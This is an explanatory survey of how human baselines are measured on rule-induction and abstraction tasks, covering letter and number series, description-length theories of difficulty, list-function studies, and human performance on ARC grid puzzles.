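# Human baselines on rule-induction and abstraction tasks, and what they show about general ability

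## What rule-induction tasks ask, and what a human baseline is

A rule-induction task gives a few examples of a hidden rule and asks the solver to apply the rule to a new case. The examples may be the first terms of a number sequence, pairs of coloured grids, or the opening moves of a game that comes without instructions. Letter and number series have appeared in intelligence tests since at least the 1930s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use similar tasks to compare machines with people. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Its first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of grid puzzles, and the third, ARC-AGI-3 (2026), consists of small games. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with a person's breadth of ability.

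Such comparisons need a human baseline, a figure for how well people do on the same tasks. According to figures gathered in the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), the best AI systems now score higher than the average human participant on the grid puzzles in the benchmark's first two versions. What that result means for claims of general ability depends on what the tasks require and how researchers measured human performance.

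### One sequence, two answers

A solver asked for the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 4 may notice that each number is twice the one before and answer 8. Another may notice that the steps between the numbers are 1 and 2, expect a step of 3, and answer 7. Written as formulas, the first rule is a(n+1) = 2·a(n) and the second is a(n+1) = a(n) + n, both starting from a(1) = 1. Both rules produce the three given terms, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

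More terms do not remove this ambiguity. A fourth term of 8 rules out the adding rule, but infinitely many other rules match doubling up to that point and then diverge from it. The formula 2^(n−1) + c·(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) gives 1, 2, 4, 8 for every value of c, and c can be chosen to give any fifth term. That formula is contrived, but some rival rules arise naturally. If n points are placed on the edge of a disc and the disc is cut along the straight lines between them, the largest possible number of pieces runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 as n increases from 1 to 6.

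A solver who answers at all must therefore prefer some rules to others before seeing the examples. This preference, called the solver's prior, determines which of the rules that fit the examples the solver tries first. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that the rule gives to the data. Doubling and adding both predict 1, 2, 4 with certainty, so these terms don't change their relative probability. A solver who initially thought doubling was three times as likely as adding still thinks so after seeing all three. On an item like this, a solver is marked correct only if its prior resembles that of the person who wrote the answer key.

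### Rules as programs

A common proposal is to prefer simple rules, which requires a way to measure simplicity. Program induction provides one by treating the hidden rule as a short program that the solver must recover from its inputs and outputs. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes a line of models in cognitive science that do this with Bayesian inference, weighing a program's complexity against how well it fits the data. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) applies a related idea to ARC. Its solver, adapted from a system called DreamCoder, lists candidate programs in a purpose-built language and checks each against the examples, starting with the simplest. The reasoning is that the shortest program that solves a task is the most likely to be correct.

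The ideal form of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data:

K_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the data, p a program, ℓ(p) its length in bits, and U the machine or programming language that runs it. A thousand doublings have low complexity because one line of code prints them all, while a random string has no program much shorter than itself. If a solver gives each program a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ(p)), a rule one bit shorter than another starts out twice as probable.

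Which rule is shortest depends on U, the machine or language in which the rules are written. In a language with a built-in instruction for doubling, "start at 1 and keep doubling" is the shorter account of 1, 2, 4. In a language whose basic instruction adds the loop counter to a running total, the adding rule is shorter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the standard result that changing the machine shifts K by no more than a fixed constant, the length of an interpreter that translates one machine's programs for the other. This constant hardly matters for long data, but with three numbers or three small grids it can outweigh everything else. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) had already remarked that the result gives some stability only for values of K that are not very small.

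There is a further difficulty, which is that no procedure can compute K. The C-test, a letter-series test that Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, gets round it with a variant by the mathematician Leonid Levin that also charges for running time:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log τ(p) }

where p again ranges over programs that produce x and τ(p) is the number of steps p takes. The sum has a concrete meaning. A search that works through all programs, giving each a growing share of time, finds the right one within about 2^ℓ(p) · τ(p) steps, and Kt is the logarithm of that number. It measures how much searching a problem takes for a solver with no better idea than to try everything. Legg and Hutter remarked in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had yet led to a usable test.

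The C-test excludes ambiguous series such as 1, 2, 4. It includes a series only if no program of comparable length continues it differently, a condition called unquestionability. Hernández-Orallo gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails. The rule "the nth letter, n times" continues it with c, the rule "one a, then each later letter twice" continues it with d, and the two rules are about equally long. Showing more letters removes the ambiguity once rival rules need awkward exceptions to fit the series.

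### An ARC puzzle

Johnson and colleagues ran the first behavioural study of people on ARC, and they used a simple practice puzzle. The left of the screen shows a few example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid. The inputs contain a red line and a cyan line. In the outputs, the red line extends horizontally, the cyan line extends vertically, and the cell where they cross is yellow. The right of the screen shows a new input beside a blank three-by-three grid. The participant has to resize the blank grid, colour its cells and submit it. One cell of the wrong colour makes the whole answer wrong.

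The other puzzles in the first two versions follow the same format. Chollet (2019) gives an average of about 3.3 example pairs per task. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee point out that a full-sized grid therefore allows 10^900 possible answers, and only one of them earns credit. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, but the usual number is now two, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Each task has its own rule, so a solver cannot learn one rule and reuse it.

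Chollet designed ARC tasks to draw only on core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for the elementary notions of objects, number, space and agents that he assumes every person has. A puzzle may require counting shapes or seeing that one shape hides part of another, but never reading a word or recalling a historical fact. This restriction is meant to fix the prior, because if everyone starts with the same notions, a difference in score should reflect reasoning and not schooling. But two solvers who share these notions can still disagree about which rule to try first, because the notions don't rank the possible rules.

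ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but makes the rules more elaborate. In one of its tasks, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. ARC-AGI-3 drops the example pairs. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has a few possible actions, but is not told what they do or how to win. The player must still induce the rules, but from examples produced by making moves and watching what happens.

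### Generated tasks and authored tasks

A test's task-generating distribution is the process that decides which tasks appear and how often. This process can be a computer generator or a group of human authors with rules for selection. The choice of process matters because an average score gives more weight to the kinds of task that appear more often.

The C-test uses generated tasks. Its letter series come from programs in a very small programming language, and the designers drew them at random within each level of difficulty. Kumar and colleagues, in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020), likewise generated a family of tasks from a compositional grammar, a set of rules for building large patterns out of small parts. Anyone can inspect a generator and draw new tasks from it. But Johnson and colleagues observe that when experimenters take their concepts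 from a grammar, they study only what that grammar expresses easily. Experiments on number sequences and on rules for transforming lists can be of either kind, depending on whether the experimenter wrote the rules or sampled them.

ARC is mostly hand-written, in all three versions. Chollet made the original tasks himself, sometimes with the help of simple programs. He considered this an advantage over the C-test because there is no generator for a solver to reverse-engineer. For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that staff and partners wrote more tasks than they needed and tested them on volunteers. A task went forward only if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts. The researchers also compared the remaining tasks by eye and removed those similar enough that one program would probably solve several of them. The technical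 report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the set as "human-created".

An in-house studio built the games of ARC-AGI-3 and tested them on outside players before accepting them. According to the paper that introduced the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the developers also used description length to check that the games differed from one another. They judged two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined end to end.

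Nobody can specify the probability that an author will think of a given puzzle, and the human testing adds a second filter that does not depend on formal complexity. ARC-AGI-2 relies on at least two strangers having reached the author's answer, where the C-test relies on its rule of unquestionability. Their agreement is decent evidence that people find the answer natural, but it does not show that the answer is the shortest program in some neutral language.

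### Why the tasks attracted general claims

Rule-induction tasks are attractive partly because a program can express any pattern that a computer can produce, so a solver that could recover any program from its output would have a very general ability. Hernández-Orallo also reports some evidence from people. In early trials of the C-test, human success fell as the computed difficulty rose, and individual results correlated with scores on an ordinary IQ test. An older tradition of puzzles added to the appeal. In 1967 the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred handmade problems, in each of which the solver sees two groups of shapes and must say what separates them. Douglas Hofstadter later wrote that skill at them lies close to the core of "pure" intelligence. ARC adapted the idea, replacing the verbal answer, which is awkward to mark, with a grid that a computer can check.

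Chollet made the strongest general claim in his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the result then reveals little about how the system would handle anything else. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a learner gains new skills over some range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. If two players start with equal knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

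In the formal version each task contributes, in essence, a ratio:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The numerator is large when the solution goes well beyond anything in the training examples. Chollet defines all three quantities using description length, so their values depend on the choice of machine. In practice, nobody computes them for ARC. Hernández-Orallo says the formalism plays "no operative role" in the test, and the difficulty of the tasks is estimated by trying them on people.

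Chollet also sorted systems by how far they generalise. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a noughts-and-crosses program that has every position worked out in advance. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as an image classifier does with photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation means handling a range of related situations, including some that the system's makers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task in domains nobody specified. ARC is meant to test broad generalisation, one level below what people usually mean by general intelligence. One weakness Chollet listed is that nobody had yet established the test's validity.

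In a grid puzzle, the "skill" being acquired is the rule of that one puzzle, and the experience is its three or so examples. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, spells out this reading. Such learning is very different from learning a language or a trade over several years. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of AGI, warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle.

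### What a human baseline is

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Under this definition, the human score serves as the threshold for AGI as well as a point of reference.

A "human baseline" can refer to several quantities. It can be the share of tasks that an average participant solves, or the share that at least one or two people in a group solved. The second measure, called solvability, can be far higher on the same data because different people fail at different tasks. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the baseline is a number of moves. Each of these figures also depends on who took part and under what conditions. Johnson and colleagues paid online workers $7.50 for a session of about 40 minutes, with a possible $1 bonus. The ARC-AGI-2 participants sat in a conference room and earned at least $115 for 90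 minutes, plus $5 for every task they got right, so the two groups probably didn't try equally hard.

Benchmark guidelines call for this kind of detail. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for assessing benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark explains how its makers measured human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of participants, the resources they had, and any difference between the human test and the machine's. Reports fall well short of these guidelines, at least in the neighbouring field of questions about images. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both pictures and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

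Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that ARC-AGI-1's makers never measured an official human baseline under consistent conditions for the hidden tasks used in competitions. Two people had tried those tasks and solved nearly all of them. Outside researchers ran larger studies with online workers, but they used the public tasks, and the public evaluation tasks have generally turned out easier than the hidden ones. Any gap between a machine's score on the hidden tasks and those workers' scores could therefore partly reflect the difference in tasks.

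## Difficulty: what makes a sequence or a list rule hard for people

Human baselines depend on how hard people find the tasks, and psychologists began studying this early, using letter series. Louis and Thelma Thurstone used such series in their 1941 work on intelligence tests. According to *Components of Inductive Reasoning* (Pellegrino and Glaser, 1980), the Thurstones treated them as a measure of a mental ability they named Induction. They suspected that this ability might be the same as *g*, the general factor Charles Spearman had proposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

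In 1963 Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky published a program that completed letter series of the Thurstones' type, intended as a model of human problem solving. Because a program has to spell out every operation, theirs gave psychologists a list of steps at which a person might fail.

### Working through a letter series

*Process training derived from a computer simulation theory* (Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino, 1976) divides Simon and Kotovsky's account into four steps. The solver detects relations between letters, finds the length of the repeating unit (the period), combines the relations and the period into a description of the pattern, and uses it to write more letters. A letter can be the same as an earlier one, or come just after or just before it in the alphabet, and these three relations are enough for all the Thurstone problems.

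Take the series a, b, m, c, d, m, e, f, m. The letter m returns at every third place, which suggests a period of three and divides the series into the groups abm, cdm and efm. Each of the other letters comes right after the previous one in the alphabet, both within a group, as b follows a, and between groups, as c follows b. The solver therefore needs to keep track of only one place in the alphabet, starting at a. The series can be described as a repeating set of steps: write the current letter and move on one, do the same again, then write m. Continuing from where the series stops, these steps give g, h, m.

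The series n, p, a, o, q, a, p, r, a, q also has a period of three and a letter that never changes, but its other letters form two separate runs, n, o, p, q and p, q, r. The solver has to keep track of two places in the alphabet and remember which one to use next. The next two letters are s and a. This series takes a longer description, so on Simon and Kotovsky's account it should be harder.

Simon and Kotovsky wrote these descriptions in a compact notation and counted the characters in each. In high-school students, the rank correlation between the number of characters and the difficulty of a problem was about 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orders agreed exactly. Holzman and colleagues gave the same 15 problems, with four blanks to fill in each, to children in the first six grades of an American school. They kept the children who made mistakes on at least eight problems and divided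 them into two groups, in which the correlations were 0.79 and 0.77. In a smaller sample from another school, the correlation was 0.74.

These correlations are high for such a simple measure, but every sample worked on the same 15 patterns, which Kotovsky and Simon had used when developing the notation. The correlations are better evidence that children and teenagers struggle with the same problems than that counting characters would correctly rank new problems by difficulty.

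Holzman and colleagues found that children filling in blanks in letter sequences got 32.5% wrong when the answer repeated an earlier letter and 71.8% wrong when it was the next letter in the alphabet. The next-letter blanks were easiest in the first position of a period, while position made no reliable difference for repeated letters. Pellegrino and Glaser explain this by working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. In their account, a person has to keep track of each letter that changes but not of those that stay the same, so there is more to remember towards the end of a period.

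Pellegrino and Glaser also point out that a long description makes every step harder, so the correlation with description length doesn't show whether a person missed a relation, misjudged the period, failed to put the rule together or slipped while applying it. The 1976 study partly separated these possibilities by teaching some of the children to spot relations and periods. The training took about two hours and never included a complete series. These children's errors then fell by 32%, against 13% for children who only took the test twice. Almost all of the advantage came from blanks that needed the next letter. Only 34 children finished the experiment, but the result suggests that spotting relations and periods is part of how children solve the problems.

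Children still made mistakes when applying the rule. Several stated the pattern correctly and then became confused as they filled in the blanks. Kotovsky and Simon had reported that this was the most frequent kind of error they saw. Some language models also state a rule and then misapply it. A wrong answer to a series problem is therefore weak evidence that the solver missed the rule.

### Number series and geometric figures

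Number series add arithmetic to the task. In the series 3, 4, 5, 6, 13, 14, 15, 16, 23, the numbers rise by one within each group of four, and each group starts ten higher than the last. To find the next numbers, 24, 25 and 26, the solver has to keep in mind one rule within groups and another between groups, and know when to switch.

Holzman, Pellegrino and Glaser (1983), in *Cognitive variables in series completion*, gave a systematic set of such problems to 18 college students and to 36 fourth- and fifth-graders of average or high IQ. In each group, a few properties of the problems accounted for more than 70% of the variation in difficulty. The most important was how much information the solver had to coordinate in working memory while assembling and applying the rule.

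Adults could coordinate more information than children, but children of high IQ had no such advantage over children of average IQ. The two groups of children differed in arithmetic and in how well they handled unusual, hierarchical relations. The amount of information to coordinate did most to make a problem hard, but it did not separate the stronger children from the weaker. A test designer who makes items harder by adding to the memory load may therefore lower everyone's score without learning more about who reasons well.

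Practice with numbers also makes some series easier to recognise. LeFevre and Bisanz (1986), in *A cognitive analysis of number-series problems*, asked 16 undergraduates to judge whether four numbers formed a regular series. The students confirmed 3, 6, 9, 12 faster than 2, 5, 8, 11, although both series increase by three. Many people have learned to count in threes from three and can recognise the first series as a unit, but they have to work out the differences in the second. The students were right 98.6% of the time, so this experiment shows an effect on speed, not on success. In a second experiment, however, people who scored well on a standard number-series test differed reliably from those who scored poorly, both in recognising memorised sequences and in how efficiently they calculated. Such a test therefore partly measures familiarity with numbers.

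The finding is also relevant to description length, which depends on the language a rule is written in. People who have learned to count in threes have, in effect, a ready-made instruction for 3, 6, 9, 12. The set of such instructions a person has depends on their schooling.

Difficulty behaves in a similar way in geometric analogies, in which the solver must see how one figure turns into another and apply the same change to a third. Pellegrino and Glaser describe an experiment in which 28 undergraduates judged whether such analogies were correct. The following formula fitted the average time they needed for the correct ones, in milliseconds:

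time = 425·T + 358·E + 75·T·E + 797

E is the total number of elements, such as circles or squares, that the solver has to process, and T is the total number of transformations, such as rotations or changes of size. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in average times between types of item. The first two terms fit the idea that people deal with elements and transformations one at a time. The product term means that each extra element adds more time when there are more transformations. Operations that are easy separately can therefore be hard in combination. This is relevant to grid puzzles, which often require several changes to several objects.

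### Computing difficulty in advance

Simon and Kotovsky started from existing test problems and asked why some were harder than others. The C-test instead starts from a computed difficulty, k, and uses series that match it. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) summarises k as roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that produces the series. The test uses series from k = 7 to k = 14 because the designers themselves found lower values trivial and higher ones very hard.

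In the early trials, people succeeded less often as k rose, as the theory requires. This is a fairly loose test, because a measure can get the difficulty levels right and still rank individual series badly. Results also correlated with IQ scores, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the procedure as amateur and remark that many other difficult tasks would show such a correlation too.

Research on memory provides a better-controlled test of description length. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues played or showed people short sequences made of two stimuli, A and B. Each sequence repeated many times, and participants had to detect occasional wrong items. The researchers computed the shortest description of each sequence in a small language with instructions for repeating, alternating and nesting patterns. ABABABAB is simple in such a language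 because it needs only one instruction to alternate and a number of repetitions, whereas an irregular sequence of the same length needs several instructions.

Across five experiments, people rated sequences with longer descriptions as more complex and were worse at detecting violations in them. Learning how often one item follows another also explained some of the results, but adding description length improved the fit. Description length also did better than six earlier measures of complexity. This is good evidence that people compress what they remember into something like a program. It is less direct evidence about rule induction, because participants had already heard the whole sequence and didn't need to choose between rival continuations.

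The success of this measure depends on choosing the right language. The mathematical theory permits any general-purpose programming language, but Planton and colleagues chose instructions that they thought people's minds might use. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* takes the same approach to number series. It defines the complexity of a series relative to a model of a human problem solver and uses the result to build a program that takes the number-series part of an IQ test. Such measures predict human difficulty because they contain assumptions about people, so they need not predict what is hard for a machine.

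### List functions

Letter series allow only a small range of rules. A list function, which is a rule that turns one list of numbers into another, can involve almost any operation that a short program can perform. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that removes duplicates and sorts the remaining numbers from largest to smallest, so that 7, 2, 7, 91, 19, 19, 5, 44 becomes 91, 44, 19, 7, 5, 2.

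How hard a list function is to learn depends partly on which examples the solver sees, because some reveal much more about the rule than others. If the list 76 becomes 76, the rule could be to sort the list, reverse it or leave it alone. If 2, 2, 2, 2 becomes 2, none of these rules fits, but "keep only the first number" does. An example with more than one number in its output would exclude that rule too.

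Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues measured human learning on such functions in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024). Each function had 11 trials. On each trial, participants saw an input list and predicted the output, with the correct answers from all earlier trials available as examples. The first prediction was a guess, and the last followed ten examples, which gives a learning curve for each function. Accuracy generally rose over the trials, but the shape of the curve varied between functions, and some functions were still hard on the last trials.

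In the same paper, Rule and colleagues proposed a model of how people find the rules. A search that works upwards from the shortest programs soon has too many candidates to check. With 20 elementary instructions, there are 400 combinations of two and 3.2 million combinations of five. Their model uses larger moves, each of which revises a whole program, so it may need only a few revisions to reach a program that is long when written in elementary instructions. On 100 functions, the model matched human learning better than the alternatives and needed far less search. The researchers considered the amount of computation consistent with conservative estimates of human thinking time.

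Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, disagree on that last point. The model goes through as many as 500,000 programs for each new example, and they think people consider far fewer. They also point out that Rule and colleagues modelled only the easier 100 of the 250 functions in the behavioural data.

In their own model, every candidate rule has two parts, a description in English and a short program in the language Python. A language model, mainly GPT-4, proposes the candidates after seeing the examples. The computer then runs each program and gives the rule a weight by Bayes' rule:

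p(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ p(h) · p(e₁ | h) · … · p(e_T | h)

Here h is a candidate rule and e₁ to e_T are the examples so far. For list functions, the prior p(h) is inversely proportional to the length of the description, so a rule that takes twice as many words starts with half the weight. Each example the program reproduces multiplies the weight by 1 − θ, and each one it gets wrong multiplies it by θ, a small probability that the example is faulty. If θ is 0.01, a mismatch leaves a rule with 1/99 of the weight a match would have, a far larger reduction than a few extra words would cause. When a new example arrives, the language model revises the surviving candidates and the weighing starts again.

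With five proposals, this model predicted average human accuracy on the 250 functions far better than the program-rewriting model did with 500,000. It also came closest to the human learning curve on 70 of 100 functions. The rewriting model came closest on about half of the other 30, and a version of the new model that processed all the examples at once came closest on the rest. That version also predicted average accuracy less well than the new model did, which suggests that seeing the examples one after another affects what people learn.

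The two proposal counts are not comparable measures of effort, because a proposal in the older model is a mechanical step in a search, while each proposal from GPT-4 draws on a very large network trained on a vast amount of human writing. Much of GPT-4's search has in effect already happened in training. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that this training gives the language model some human priors. That is probably a large part of why it predicts people so well, because it first tries the rules that people would think of first. They also fitted θ to the human data, though with cross-validation, estimating it on one part of the data and testing it on another. The result supports the view that people consider a few good guesses, but it leaves open where people get those guesses, since nobody reads as much text as GPT-4 was trained on.

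### The order of the examples

The same model reproduces an order effect that description length alone cannot explain. In an experiment by Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman, people saw members of a hidden set of numbers one at a time and judged which other numbers belonged to it. When the sequence was 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, people tended to settle on the rule "numbers around 30". When 31 came second to last, they settled on "multiples of three" and ignored the exception.

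Both groups saw the same seven numbers. The formula above is a product, so the order of its factors makes no difference, and a solver who could weigh every possible rule would reach the same conclusion in either order. A person who keeps only a few candidates may have dropped the better rule before seeing the decisive evidence. When Thaker and colleagues had people memorise three numbers during the task, they stuck to their early guesses even more. Piriyakulkij and colleagues produced the same effect in their model by cutting the number of candidates from 70 to 20.

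In the game Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that their model eventually matched human players less well as they let it consider more possibilities. How hard a rule is for people thus depends on the limits of human memory and attention as well as on the rule's structure, and a machine without those limits can differ greatly from people in which tasks are easy or hard for it.

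### How language models do on list functions

Parab and colleagues worked on the 100 functions that Rule and colleagues had modelled, aiming to solve as many as people do rather than to predict which ones people find hard. They tested hypothesis search, in which a language model writes 64 guesses about the rule in English, condenses them to eight, and turns each of these into up to eight Python programs. The programs run on the examples, and the model can revise the failures up to three times. By the researchers' count, one task may require 257 calls to the model.

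The number of functions this procedure acquired rose over the trials much as it did for people. GPT-4o and Codex, two OpenAI models that had to write a program directly from the examples, solved fewer. A function counted as acquired on a trial if it was solved at least once, which is a more lenient standard than average accuracy. The procedure was right on 62% of individual test examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its lower score doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

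Parab and colleagues also found that at least one of the 64 guesses matched the true rule in only 46% of trials. When one did, the odds of a correct final answer were about 17 times as high. The bottleneck was therefore generating the correct rule. Once the system had a correct program, the computer could apply it without losing its place, whereas the children in the letter-series experiments sometimes had the rule and still filled in the wrong letters. Two solvers can therefore have the same total score but different weaknesses, and a change in the tasks may help one and hurt the other. Longer lists, for instance, would add to a person's memory load but have little effect on a Python program.

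### A short program that took IQ tests

A system can reach a human score on series problems without a language model. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a Perl program of about 960 lines that took standard IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it scored above the human average of 100 on some of them. The program was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

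The program relied on IQ tests having only a small number of question formats. It did well at finding a missing letter or number in a series and at finding a beginning or ending that completes several words. For the word questions it used a list of 25,143 words. For number series it checked a short list of patterns, including constant differences, constant ratios, squares, cubes, the Fibonacci sequence (in which each number is the sum of the two before it) and some mixtures. In 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, for example, the differences are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, so the next difference is 13 and the answer is 32. On formats it could not handle, such as picking the odd one out, the program was given the score expected from random guessing.

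Nobody thought the program was intelligent, and its developers built it to make that point. A person who can continue such a series can usually do many other things, because people acquire these abilities together, but the program could do nothing else. Its score was therefore early evidence that a machine can reach the human average on a rule-induction test without the general ability that the test is supposed to indicate.

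Dowe and Hernández-Orallo developed the argument in reply to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to submit their systems to a battery of IQ tests. Psychologists have refined these tests for over a century to distinguish between people, taking for granted much that nearly all people share. Spearman had held that any test can be used to measure intelligence as long as its scores correlate with *g*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that this correlation, found in a population of people, need not hold for machines. A simple program could complete series, for example, although series completion correlates strongly with *g* in people. Most computers at the time could not read distorted letters, a task that presumably has little to do with *g*.

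An examiner could respond by selecting questions that current machines fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that this would turn the test into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. A CAPTCHA distinguishes people from current machines, but it doesn't measure intelligence, and its makers have to replace it whenever machines learn to solve it.

They add that there is no natural population of machines from which to calculate an average or decide which items are difficult. A programmer can easily write a machine that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with a person and a simple program that both attempted 25 letter series. They plotted the share of series that each solved, ψ(h), against difficulty h,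 and defined capability as the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They defined generality separately, so that it is highest when a solver succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. The program had greater capability than the person but less generality. Its curve rose and fell repeatedly because its success depended on whether a series suited its method, and depended little on the computed difficulty. One person and one program are too few to establish a general pattern, but the case shows how a higher total score can hide failures on items that a person would find easy.

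Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the difficulty of a test for machines should come from theory, not human results. They proposed universal tests, meant for any kind of subject, with difficulty computed in advance. But the difficulty of C-test items was already computed in advance, and the Perl program still scored slightly better than people, including on some series with high k. Computing each item's difficulty evidently does not prevent a program from doing as well as people on a test whose items are all of one type.

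A more practical reply is to design tests so that specialised programs are not worth writing. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017) surveyed about thirty programs that took intelligence tests, from the 1960s onwards, and found that few attempted more than one kind of test. They recommend replacing fixed collections of questions with many different generators that produce new ones. Without enough variety, a developer could write a separate solver for each type of question and a small program to choose between them. New types could come from combining old ones, and the test's makers would have to keep renewing the material so that no system could memorise it.

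This would have stopped Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program, which had a fixed set of patterns. It would be a weaker defence against a system that can write a new program for each task, as the list-function models do. Such a system is more general than the Perl program. How much more general depends on how different the new types of task are from those covered in its training.

*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, drops the human comparison altogether. It proposes what it calls a "human-agnostic" test of advanced AI models, based on compressing and predicting data, with a scale derived from the mathematics of randomness. Such a test does not depend on choosing questions that people can answer and machines cannot. It can rank machines, but it cannot show whether any has reached the human level unless people take it too.

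## Typical, best and pooled performance: people on ARC grid puzzles

Published human scores on ARC's grid puzzles range from under 50% to 100%. Differences in ability explain only part of this range. In the largest study, people's first attempts at one set of 400 puzzles succeeded 47.8% of the time, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person within three attempts. Whether a machine has reached the human level on these puzzles therefore depends on which figure it is compared with.

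### Online workers on the first version

Johnson and colleagues recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person tried 10 of 40 puzzles, had up to three attempts at each, and learned after every attempt whether it was right. On average, 83.8% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it, though only 38.1% solved the hardest one. The most common score was ten out of ten. As with letter series, people did worse on puzzles whose solutions took more words to explain, with a correlation of −0.50.

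The 40 puzzles were probably easier than ARC as a whole. They came from the public training set, and the researchers left out any puzzle with more than one test grid or an answer grid larger than 15 by 15 cells. A program that had won an ARC competition solved 57.5% of these 40 puzzles but only 21% of the competition's hidden ones. Its developers could study the public puzzles while writing it, which may account for part of the difference. Still, 83.8% is best read as a score on small and fairly easy puzzles.

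Three members of that team then took part in a much larger study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which collected answers to all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 400 from the training set and 400 from a harder evaluation set. The study recruited 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers and gave most of them five random puzzles from one of the sets. On average, ten to twelve people tried each puzzle. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle, again with feedback, and no time limit for any single puzzle.

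| | Training set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average success, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average success, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Range for three attempts, allowing for dropouts | 73.3–77.2% | 55.9–68.9% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Machines now usually get two attempts, so the closest human figure to compare with their scores on the evaluation set is 60.2%. This comparison slightly favours people, because the workers knew their first answer was wrong before they gave a second and, in the few puzzles with several test grids, had to solve only one.

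The second attempt raised the workers' score on the evaluation set by about a quarter, but it raised the score of one of the best AI systems of the time by less than a tenth, from 38.5% to 42%. LeGris and colleagues took this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. The comparison is not a fair test of self-correction, though, because the system had no feedback to learn from. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs and chose its answers by a majority vote among them.

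On the evaluation set, 242 of 946 workers left before finishing, and those who stayed may have been better at the puzzles or more interested in them. To see how much this could matter, the researchers filled in each missing result with a randomly chosen puzzle, counting it as a failure in 1,000 simulations and as a success in another 1,000. They consider both assumptions unrealistic, but the resulting range of 13 percentage points on the evaluation set is about as wide as the gap between the average scores on the two sets.

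Participants also varied widely around these averages. On the evaluation set, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. If every participant had a 64.2% chance of solving each puzzle, about 11% would have solved all five (0.642^5) and fewer than 1% would have solved none (0.358^5). Dropouts who tried only one or two puzzles add to both extremes, but they are unlikely to explain all of the variation. The average therefore combines people who found the puzzles easy with others who solved almost none or hardly tried.

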